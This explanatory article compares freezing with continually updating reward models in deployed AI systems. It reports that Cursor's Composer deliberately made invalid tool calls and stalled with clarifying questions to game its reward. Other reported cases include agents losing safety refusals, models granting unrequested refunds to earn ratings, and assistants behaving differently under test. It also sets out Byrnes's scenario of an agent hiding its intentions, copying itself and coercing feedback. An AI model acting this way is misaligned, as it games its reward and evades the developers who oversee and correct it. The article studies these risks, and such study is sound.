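# Freezing versus continually updating reward models in deployed AI systems

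## What a reward model does and what can be frozen

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output, in place of a human judge. Companies that make chat assistants and coding tools use reward models in training, where the system produces far more responses than people could read and score. The system trained on these scores is called the policy. After releasing a policy, its developers can freeze the reward model as it was on release day or keep updating it as people use the product and react to it.

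Reward models for language mostly come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, researchers first applied RLHF to control problems, then to summarising text and following instructions, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method that most later work starts from. They began with GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but much worse at following instructions, and hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers for it to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, with a ranking of nine responses giving 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time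 on which response in a pair was better.

The next step fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with the part that predicts the next word swapped for one that outputs a single number. What links the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that is much older than language models. If response A gets the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

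$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.7. The gap is 1.4, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.80 that an annotator picks A. Scores of 12.1 and 10.7 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the gap, so a score has no meaning on its own. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Here the penalty is 0.22 if the annotator picks A and 1.62 if the annotator picks B, and the larger penalty changes the parameters much more.

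Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied the training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time, which is close to how often the contractors agreed with each other. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic checked the predicted probabilities as well as which response people would prefer. Reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness followed the curve above very closely. But that check covered responses like those in the training data, and the team saw serious failures once training pushed scores far higher.

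In the last step the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. This works up to a point. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that trains too hard against it ends up with responses that score well and are worse, a failure known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore keep a copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives an objective that amounts to

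$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If the new policy writes a response twenty times as often as the reference policy would, the penalty on that response is 0.3 points with $\beta$ at 0.1, which is too small to cancel A's lead of 1.4 over B. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty rises to 1.5 points, which is enough to cancel it.

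### What runs while a user chats

In the usual arrangement, a chat assistant's reward model is used only during training, and the policy writes the answers users see without it. Refitting the reward model therefore doesn't affect users unless the developer also trains the policy against the new version and releases the result.

A new reward model immediately changes what people see if it chooses among candidate answers at the moment of use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside two others, supplying the signal in reinforcement learning and filtering examples for later training. Bai and colleagues used a reward model to choose answers for part of their data collection. Their system typically drafted 16 replies, and the reward model picked which to show. The system was slow enough that the crowdworkers complained,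 and Anthropic raised their pay.

Outside such cases, a deployed system has three parts that can stay fixed or change independently: the reward model, the policy's weights (the parameters that training adjusts), and any text the system stores or gives the policy before it answers. Changes to this text can account for a surprising amount of the system's adaptation. *Memento-Skills (2026)* notes that cost and complexity lead most developers to deploy agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) with fixed weights. Any adaptation must then come through the policy's input.

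Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how far this goes. They work for a company that builds memory systems, so they have an interest in the answer. They kept the policy's weights fixed on a set of simulated bank-service tasks and let it write short rules for itself after each attempt. The open-weights model Mistral Large reached 1.6 times its original success rate when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the right solution after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with Mistral's rules than with none, and Mistral gained from Sonnet's, so what the system had learned was stored outside either model's weights.

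Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two routes directly on coding, database and similar tasks. Keeping records of past attempts in the policy's context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% with no change to the weights, and training the weights as well brought it to 51.6%. Automatic graders supplied the reward in that study, so here the weights changed while the scorer did not. (These are tasks with checkable answers. The split might look different where quality is a matter of taste.)

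A change in an assistant's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that its reward model has changed. After an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI first rewrote the standing instructions that precede every conversation and then restored the older weights (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

### How often developers update

The simplest schedule is to fit a reward model once, train the policy against it and ship the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, whose work is the usual example of this schedule, noted that the comparison and training steps could repeat indefinitely, with people judging each new policy's responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* says that commercial RLHF is "rarely a single pass" and describes developers revising preference data, safety policies and reward models as they go. Some of that repetition happens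 before release. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and a developer could run all of them without feedback from the public.

After release, developers typically run a new round of training for each new version of a model. OpenAI reports that it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between the model's launch in May 2024 and May 2025. Each involved new post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. OpenAI describes the reward as a weighted mixture of signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its published statement of how models should behave, and whether users like them. It says it is always experimenting with new signals, and the April 2025 update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

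So a model that is frozen between releases can still change from one release to the next. Someone who used GPT-4o for an ordinary week used fixed weights, but over a year they used several versions, and the developer could have revised the reward before each one. Arguments about freezing also tend to leave out the mixture of reward signals. A developer could leave every reward model untouched and still change what the policy learns to do by changing how much each signal counts. Anyone who wants the scorer fixed therefore has to specify whether the mixture is fixed too.

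Some schedules are faster. Bai and colleagues refitted their reward models about once a week. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes turning users' reactions into a new version of the policy in about five hours.

At the extreme, each person has a separate reward. *Externalization in LLM Agents (2026)* points out that ordinary weights suit this badly, because one set serves millions of users and can't distinguish between them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling (2026)* proposes showing the reward model a few of a person's past choices, along with how long each took, and having it infer that person's preferences on the spot. The evidence so far comes from synthetic data and records of human decisions. The proposal also makes the word "frozen" ambiguous, because the reward model's parameters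 could stay fixed for years while its scores differed for every user.

### Whose feedback

Who provides the feedback a reward model is trained on is a separate question from how often the model changes. The contractors and crowdworkers in the studies above are annotators, who are paid to judge responses under instructions and usually see two or more side by side. They are also few in number, and about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the early data that Bai and colleagues collected. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Annotators are also judging answers to someone else's problem, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who reads only the prompt may mistake what its writer wanted.

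User feedback comes from those writers and includes ratings, emoji reactions, corrections, and traces of behaviour such as whether a programmer keeps the code that an assistant wrote. It is far more plentiful than paid judgement and reflects real needs, but it is harder to interpret. A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another, so it can't be used in the Bradley–Terry formula without a further step, and the person who gave it may have been pleased for any number of reasons. In Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, an early essay on such systems, Lambert ranked paid judgement above signals from ordinary use for quality and below them for quantity.

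Anthropic's weekly update cycle relied on feedback from crowdworkers rather than users. Evidence that frequent updating helps therefore doesn't necessarily support learning from users.

### Three things called drift

Much of the argument over freezing turns on "drift", and writers use the word for changes that have little to do with each other.

Preference drift is a change in what people want. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured something close to it in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Among the roughly 400 participants who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed 6–20% of the time on average. Some of these changes are surely noise, caused for example by tiredness. Other participants seemed to change how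 they decided, for instance by weighing fewer factors in later sessions. Choosing who gets a kidney is hard, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly people's preferences about chatbot answers change.

Distribution shift is a change in the responses that the reward model has to score, and it can happen even when people's preferences stay the same. A developer fits the reward model to responses from an early policy. Training then changes the policy, which begins to produce responses unlike any in the comparison data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* shows that more data of the original kind may not help, because the parameters that best fit the old responses may not best fit the new ones. This shift can occur within a single training run, before the product has any users.

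The remaining sense is change in the reward model itself, where retraining alters its parameters and the same response gets a different score. Freezing prevents this by definition but does not address the other two. The KL penalty helps only partly, because it limits how far the policy can move but, as *Controllable AI (2026)* notes, does not correct a reward that has become outdated.

In principle, a developer can distinguish between preference drift, a change in the reward model, and distribution shift. The developer can show people a pair of old responses that they judged last year. If their choices have changed by more than noise would explain, their preferences have drifted. The developer can also score the same pair with the reward model. If the gap between the two scores has changed, so has the reward model. This test uses the gap because refitting a model can raise all its raw scores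 by a constant without changing its predictions. If neither people's choices nor the gap has changed, but people disagree with the reward model about what the policy writes today, distribution shift is the likely cause.

### Three positions

What to do after release depends on which of these changes seems most dangerous. People who favor freezing the reward model worry most that it will change, particularly if users cause the change. Advocates of continual updating, meaning repeated retraining on feedback from the deployed system, think a fixed reward model will become outdated as the people it stands in for and the policy it scores change. A third proposal is to let the reward model learn from its users for a limited period and then freeze it, much as early experience calibrates some animal drives, which then stay fixed.

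## The case for keeping the reward model fixed after release

People who favor keeping the reward model fixed after release think its developers should decide when it changes, and should ship each change in a new, tested version. Users' ratings and corrections can inform the next version, but they don't alter the current one. Supporters can hold this view even if they doubt the reward model is right on release day.

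Most of the writing that supports keeping the reward model fixed is about deployed systems as a whole, and much of it is about the policy's weights. It is relevant to the reward model because a developer who refits the reward model on users' feedback, trains the policy against it and releases the result immediately gives users an untested policy. There are four main arguments against doing that.

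### Test results expire

Safety test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested. A system that learns from its users keeps changing after release, so the results stop applying at some point, and nobody can tell when without testing again.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and its developer releases it. If its weights stay fixed, those findings hold until the next version. If its weights instead change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, its behaviour can change in several ways without an attacker. Security researchers discuss exploits with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploits. Users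 push back on refusals, mostly over legitimate requests, and it refuses less. It might also learn to recognise the style of formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, express the difference formally. They treat each response $y$ as a draw from

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $z_{s,t}$ is the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, including its weights and stored memories. In a frozen system, $z$ never leaves its release value, so a given prompt has the same distribution of responses for every user on every date. This is what allows a tester to generalise from a sample. If 1,000 test prompts produce no failures, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is very likely below about 0.3%. For a frozen system, that bound still holds next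 year, provided that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. For a system that learns, it holds on the day of the test.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that safety results can expire as a system learns from its own work. One agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it worked through three rounds of software tasks and wrote down strategies from them, it refused 54.4% with those strategies in its context. The researchers also trained small models on coding problems that the models set for themselves. In tests every 10 steps, safety trended downward throughout the 200 steps of training.

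Freezing the reward model would not have prevented either decline, because the agent's weights never changed and the self-training used no user ratings. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also notes that memory defaults and system instructions can change a fixed model's behavior across sessions. The argument from testing therefore supports freezing the reward model only as part of freezing the system.

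Developers could test again after every update, but Chan (2026) argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. She also warns that a system may adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results feed back into its learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that testing every step is infeasible when a system adapts often and separately to each user. Their objection seems weaker for a single shared reward model refitted once a week, because testers would have only one new version to examine each week.

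### Training last

Later training can undo earlier training, because the same weights hold what a model can do and what it has learned to refuse. At present, developers carry out the last stage of training, so they can correct unwanted behavior left over from earlier stages and no later training will undo the correction. If the system keeps learning from users' feedback after release, that feedback could undo the developers' corrections.

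Subramani, Arike and colleagues call this the loss of the last-mover advantage in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. Their third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, gives the example of data filtering. A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but a system that keeps learning during use can pick up that material later. Someone could teach it the material deliberately, one harmless-looking piece at a time.

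Updating a reward model on user behavior can erase preferences it learned from annotators. Suppose annotators have trained a coding assistant's reward model to prefer code that checks its inputs, but users in a hurry accept shorter code without the checks. If the developer refits the reward model on what users accept, it will lose that preference once enough acceptances have come in. The developer can slow this by keeping the annotators' comparisons in the data and giving them extra weight, but then has to decide how much weight to give them.

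In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche describes a less direct way to lose a correction. If a model refuses a request because it classifies it as harmful, later learning that changes how it classifies such requests may end the refusal, even though nobody trained the model to stop refusing.

Subramani and colleagues also expect some systems to revise their own values. An agent that notices a conflict between being helpful and being honest might settle it with a simpler and broader principle, much as someone with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian. A chatbot without lasting memory loses that reasoning when the chat ends, but a system that learns can keep its conclusions, and these can spread if many copies share memories or weight updates. Subramani and colleagues accept that some such changes would be improvements. Their forecasts are about more capable agents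 and concern the policy's values more than the reward model's.

Developers could also try to regain the final influence on the system before it is redeployed. The post suggests a small amount of character training, meaning training on the values and manner the developer wants, before each daily redeployment. How much would be enough is an open question, but it presumably depends on how much the system learned that day.

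### Who sets the incentives

Before release, a developer picks the training tasks and decides what counts as success. If a task rewards cheating, the developer can repair it or drop it. After release, users choose the tasks, and success is whatever satisfies them. A system that keeps learning from use therefore responds to incentives that nobody chose with its values in mind. Subramani and colleagues compare this to the way jobs can change people. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and sales work can make people more manipulative.

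They point to an existing case. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that trains an assistant on its users' replies, and they tried it on users played by a language model. One user was a student who wanted help with homework but didn't want it to look like AI's work. Whenever an answer contained bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result, the student asked for a rewrite. An off-the-shelf language model read each reply and voted on whether the assistant's previous answer had been good, and the policy trained on those votes and on hints taken from the corrections. On average the assistant needed about 19 sessions to learn to write in the disguised style without being asked. When the same model also served a simulated teaching assistant who graded the homework and a teacher who commented on it, it needed about 12. (The student was presumably hiding something from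 those two, and sharing a model with them made it quicker.)

The harm here is slight, and the method worked as its designers intended. But the case shows that a scorer's parameters can stay fixed while its scores follow whatever the user wants, because its input includes the user's reaction. Freezing a reward model for the sake of its incentives therefore works only if the standard it applies also stays fixed. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns this way.

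Business use creates its own incentives. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that learns that customers who get refunds tend to give good ratings, and starts offering refunds nobody has requested. They wrote 40 similar short histories from sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to leading models of the time as memories. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business.

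Feedback can mislead even when every user is honest about being pleased. Suppose that 100 people push back on one of CodeBot's refusals, of whom 95 have legitimate reasons and 5 want to attack someone. If CodeBot gives in, all 100 give positive feedback. But if each legitimate user gains 1 unit of benefit and each attack does 30 units of harm, giving in produces 95 units of benefit and 150 of harm. The people harmed don't rate CodeBot, so collecting more ratings won't reveal the harm.

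A developer can inspect and change a dataset before training on it. This does not ensure that the data is good, since a company that sells subscriptions may favour data that keeps people subscribing. A fixed reward model also prevents the policy from influencing what it will later be rewarded for, a kind of influence that researchers have studied formally.

### A constant yardstick

Developers also use reward models to measure progress, and a measurement means little if the scale moves. Write $\bar r_k(\pi)$ for the average score that version $k$ of a reward model gives to policy $\pi$ on a set of prompts. If the developer updates the reward model and the policy together, the change in the average score has two parts:

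$$\bar r_2(\pi_2) - \bar r_1(\pi_1) = \left[\bar r_2(\pi_2) - \bar r_2(\pi_1)\right] + \left[\bar r_2(\pi_1) - \bar r_1(\pi_1)\right]$$

When a developer updates both the policy and the reward model, the change in average score combines the effects of both updates. Suppose the old policy averaged 1.2 under the old reward model and the new policy averages 1.6 under the new one. If the old policy's responses average 1.5 under the new reward model, only 0.1 of the 0.4 gain came from the policy. With a fixed reward model, the whole difference in scores comes from the policy.

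If a system that learns in use does harm, the cause could be its original training, something it learned later, or both. Comparing the system with an unchanged copy helps to separate these causes. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of personal assistants that started out identical. One of each pair could rewrite its own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback on its tasks, and the other could not. The assistants that updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their unchanged counterparts failed none.

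That contrast overstates the difference, because the team searched for tests that the unchanged assistant would pass and the updated one would fail. A fairer comparison covers all the candidate tests they tried, and it still shows a clear gap: the updated assistants failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. Comparing an assistant with its unchanged twin shows that self-updating as a whole contributed to a failure, but to attribute the failure to a particular update, the team would need a copy that differed only in that update.

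This argument gives the least support of the four to freezing the reward model that developers train against. A developer could keep a frozen copy for measurement and train with another copy that continues to be updated. The frozen copy might even give more reliable measurements, since a policy is less likely to overoptimise a reward model it never trains against.

### Bounded and legible updates

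The strength of the other three arguments depends on the kind of update. Subramani and colleagues call updates bounded if the system can't move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release, and legible if people can read what the system has learned. Both properties come in degrees. A file of notes in plain English is legible, and anyone who finds a bad note can delete it. Changed weights are mostly opaque, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from them. Subramani and colleagues consider the risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque. They think it somewhat unlikely that companies will release such systems to the public, though competition from open-source developers could change that.

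Refitting a reward model on user feedback is one of the more opaque kinds of update, since it changes the reward model's weights and then the policy's. The KL penalty restrains the policy's total movement if the reference policy stays the version that testers examined, but it restrains only the weekly step if each week's policy becomes the next week's reference. Suppose that CodeBot refuses 99% of requests for malware and that each weekly update lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 0.1. After one week it refuses 98.9%, a change that few tests would detect, but after 52 weeks it refuses only 35%.

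Updates that people can read can also do harm. The assistants that failed in SEABench had changed only files and tools, not weights. One had written itself a tool that left private details visible unless someone asked for them to be hidden. Someone could have found and fixed the fault, but only by reading the tool.

### Revision by the authors

Developers who freeze a reward model between releases still need a way to change what it rewards. They can do this by writing the standard down as a text and editing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it plays a large part in their training. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own responses, so that Anthropic doesn't rely on human feedback alone. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic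 Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that the company uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Ranking responses is a reward model's job, so editing the text can change what training rewards. Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that Anthropic expects to make such edits.

A written standard suits a frozen reward model because its authors can revise the standard between releases. After they change a passage, the developer produces new rankings from it and trains a new version, which testers examine before users get it. The edit has a date and an author, and people can dispute the reasons for it. User feedback can still matter, since the authors may read complaints and decide that the users are right. Freezing prevents changes that result from many separate ratings and that nobody decided to make.

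The text doesn't determine every score, however. A model has to apply it to particular responses, and a newer model may interpret the same sentence differently. A developer who wants a fixed standard therefore has to freeze both the text and the model that applies it.

### What freezing costs

Supporters of freezing concede that a frozen system goes out of date. A CodeBot trained in January has no information about software libraries released in March, can't learn a team's conventions, and repeats a mistake on the same codebase even after a hundred corrections. A frozen reward model has similar faults. It keeps giving higher scores to January's style of code, even when a newer policy has learned a better one. Any error in its scores affects every policy trained against it. The reward model also preserves the judgement of its annotators, who may want different things from the product's users.

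These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they don't show up as incidents. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which concerns robots and other agents that act in physical settings, points out that a check that rejects every update will report no harmful updates while the system learns nothing. It recommends counting the useful updates that a check rejects. In SEABench, assistants that updated themselves completed 47% of the test tasks, compared with 36% for their unchanged copies, which gives some idea of how much such updates could help.

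The usual argument for freezing a reward model is that it goes out of date predictably. A developer knows when the model was frozen and can warn users about what has changed since, whereas a continually updated model can drift without warning. This argument is reasonable for software libraries but less convincing where being out of date is itself dangerous, as when a new kind of fraud appears and the old reward model scores answers that assist it as helpful. Subramani and colleagues list quick correction among the benefits of continual learning, because a developer who saw a system misbehave in a new situation could retrain it promptly.

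Defenders of freezing argue that a replacement model is tested before release, while continual learning skips those tests. When a developer trains a second CodeBot, testers examine it before users meet it, and their findings hold until the third. This is their reply to critics who call the dispute artificial because developers replace their models every few months anyway. The reply depends on how good the tests are. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was an ordinary release with fixed weights. The reply also weakens as releases speed up. Cursor's updates come a few hours apart, and at that pace the difference between replacing a model and continually updating it depends on how much testing developers can do in those hours. Subramani and colleagues expect that companies with powerful continual learners may keep them in-house and release frozen snapshots about as often as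 they can test the snapshots.

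## The case for letting the reward model keep learning from users

A reward model is meant to reflect the preferences of a product's users, but at release it has usually learned from annotators, who are different people doing a different job. Supporters of continual updating think that only users can supply the missing feedback, and only after release, when they have a product to react to. They consider a reward model that can't change a bigger risk than one that does. If a developer freezes a reward model that overrates confident answers, every policy trained against it will learn to sound confident, however often users complain.

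### What users know that annotators don't

Unlike an annotator, the person who asked a question knows what the answer was for, and often rephrases the question or corrects the assistant when the answer doesn't work. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to measure how often this happens. They had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave some indication of what had been wrong. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were of this kind. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed satisfaction.

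Users also want different kinds of answers. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, about 60% preferred expert-level answers, while 24% wanted something a beginner could follow. Half liked long answers and 36% liked short ones. A single reward model that favours long, expert-level answers would suit the larger group in each case but keep failing the smaller one.

Rating buttons miss most user feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1–3%, and notes that those who do often hold extreme opinions. GPT-4 labelled about 12% of WildChat conversations as showing user dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. A developer who wants to learn from users therefore has to read what they write, and most of the useful feedback there will be complaints.

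A developer could simulate users instead, but Jackson and colleagues at Cursor think that a model of the user always introduces some error. They train their coding model, Composer, mainly in simulated coding environments and say this works very well, but they find a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer. The simulated computer is also imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

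### A reward that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious version of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. They would rather get feedback from someone who has eaten a cake than from an expert rating the recipe before anyone has baked it. An agent that learns from prejudgement can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, so Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks.

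No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines many of them into one reward. A user who asks to get fitter might get a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust the network. Written as a simple weighted sum, which their network need not be, the scheme is

$$\max_{w} \; F(\pi_w) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i s_i\Big]$$

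Here $s_i$ are the measured signals, $w_i$ their weights, $\pi_w$ the policy that earns the most reward under those weights, and $F$ the user's feedback on how that policy behaves. Suppose a health assistant starts with most of its weight on steps and keeps telling its user to go for walks at midnight. The user reports being exhausted, the network moves weight from steps to sleep, and the assistant learns a new routine. Much of the scheme's appeal is that one complaint can redirect a great deal of learning that itself needs no human judgement.

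Silver and Sutton think that letting the reward keep learning from users could also make AI safer. Their example is the old thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up the Earth. In their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before production got that far. They compare this to how people revise a goal they have set when they see someone gaming it, and they concede that it comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They add that a fixed system can become badly adapted when the world changes, for example in a pandemic.

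### Securing the signal

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning agents of this kind, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI may come from them. He thinks Silver and Sutton's method of correcting them with user feedback would fail because feedback is another signal an agent can try to raise. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and a capable agent rewarded for good feedback might force the user to give it.

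Developers already deal with small versions of this problem by training an agent, seeing what it does and, if they dislike the result, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for a while. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to see the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions until it has copied itself elsewhere, and correcting the reward after that would be too late.

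He doesn't think adjusting the weights would help. With 100 measured signals, the scheme searches what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit" for the combination that users like best. If an agent that pursues any of these combinations single-mindedly is dangerous, the search only moves from one dangerous reward to another.

Byrnes supports that "if" with examples and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, inviting them to write down a reward function that an agent couldn't game. His argument applies to frozen rewards too. Updating adds a feedback channel that the agent has a reason to capture, but the channel helps people correct mistakes while the agent is too weak to capture it. Silver and Sutton assume that correction will come in time, and Byrnes thinks that it eventually won't. Neither has a test for telling when an agent has become able to capture the channel. Byrnes suspects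 that developers would train away early warning signs and congratulate themselves.

He doesn't apply the argument to today's chat models, which he thinks get most of their decent behaviour from imitating people, though he sees bad behaviour increasing as training relies more on reinforcement learning. He also accepts that rewarding an agent only for results in the next hour or so might remove much of its motive to take control, while also removing its ability to make long plans.

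### Live training at Cursor

Cursor has run the debugging loop on a deployed product, and so far its rewards have been short-term. It began with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

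$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the policy gains by speaking up only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. They considered training a separate model to predict acceptance and filter out weak suggestions, as GitHub Copilot had apparently done, but chose to train Tab itself not to make them.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions users would have rejected. This helps users, since unwanted suggestions are distracting, but live training seems to have taught the model when to withhold suggestions more than how to write better code.

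Composer, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf, goes through a longer cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from these interactions and turns them into rewards.
3. It adjusts all of the policy's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
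4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

One round takes about five hours. This speed matters because the method works best on data from the version of the policy it is training, and older data would make the policy more likely to overoptimise.

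Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and Cursor reports no margins of error. The first two also measure mostly the same user reactions that training rewards, so they are better evidence that training worked as intended than that the code improved.

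This process doesn't require a learned reward model. Tab's reward is a formula that Cursor's engineers wrote, and users supply only its input. Cursor doesn't say whether a learned model helps turn reactions into rewards for Composer. The five-hour cycle updates the policy, while the rule that scores users' reactions can stay the same through many rounds until an engineer edits it.

Engineers have had to edit the reward function at least twice because Composer learned to exploit it. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a garbled request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. If, for example, success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with an 80% chance of failure is worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls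 as failures.

The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

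The two cases only partly support the lesson Jackson and colleagues draw from them. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and won't put up with cheating, so each exploit becomes a bug report. But Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, so users' displeasure with them never affected the reward. In the second case, staff watching a chart caught the problem, and the reward had been encouraging the behaviour all along. Real use produced the evidence, but people outside the loop had to find and interpret it, much as they do when a developer revises a frozen reward model between releases.

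Cursor still trains its models mostly in simulation. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pretraining of an open model, Kimi K2.5, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the real product. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. In *Cursor*, Chowdhry (2026) reports that the company attributed the new model's improvements to larger-scale training, more advanced training environments and new learning methods. The A/B figures therefore come from a model that Cursor has since replaced twice.

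Cursor's planned next steps would test Byrnes's argument more severely. Users now typically react within an hour of an edit. As Composer takes on longer tasks, they may check on it only every few hours and judge the finished result. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer. Such feedback would also reward Composer for planning further ahead, the ability that worries Byrnes.

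### Learning from recorded conversations

Jin and colleagues' study gives better evidence about how much users can teach a chat assistant, because it compares several kinds of training on the same starting model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on WildChat conversations in two ways. In the first, Llama rewrote an unsatisfactory answer based on the user's complaint, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, Llama was given a summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations, and generated 64 answers to a request. A reward model given the same summary picked the best and worst answers, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the best.

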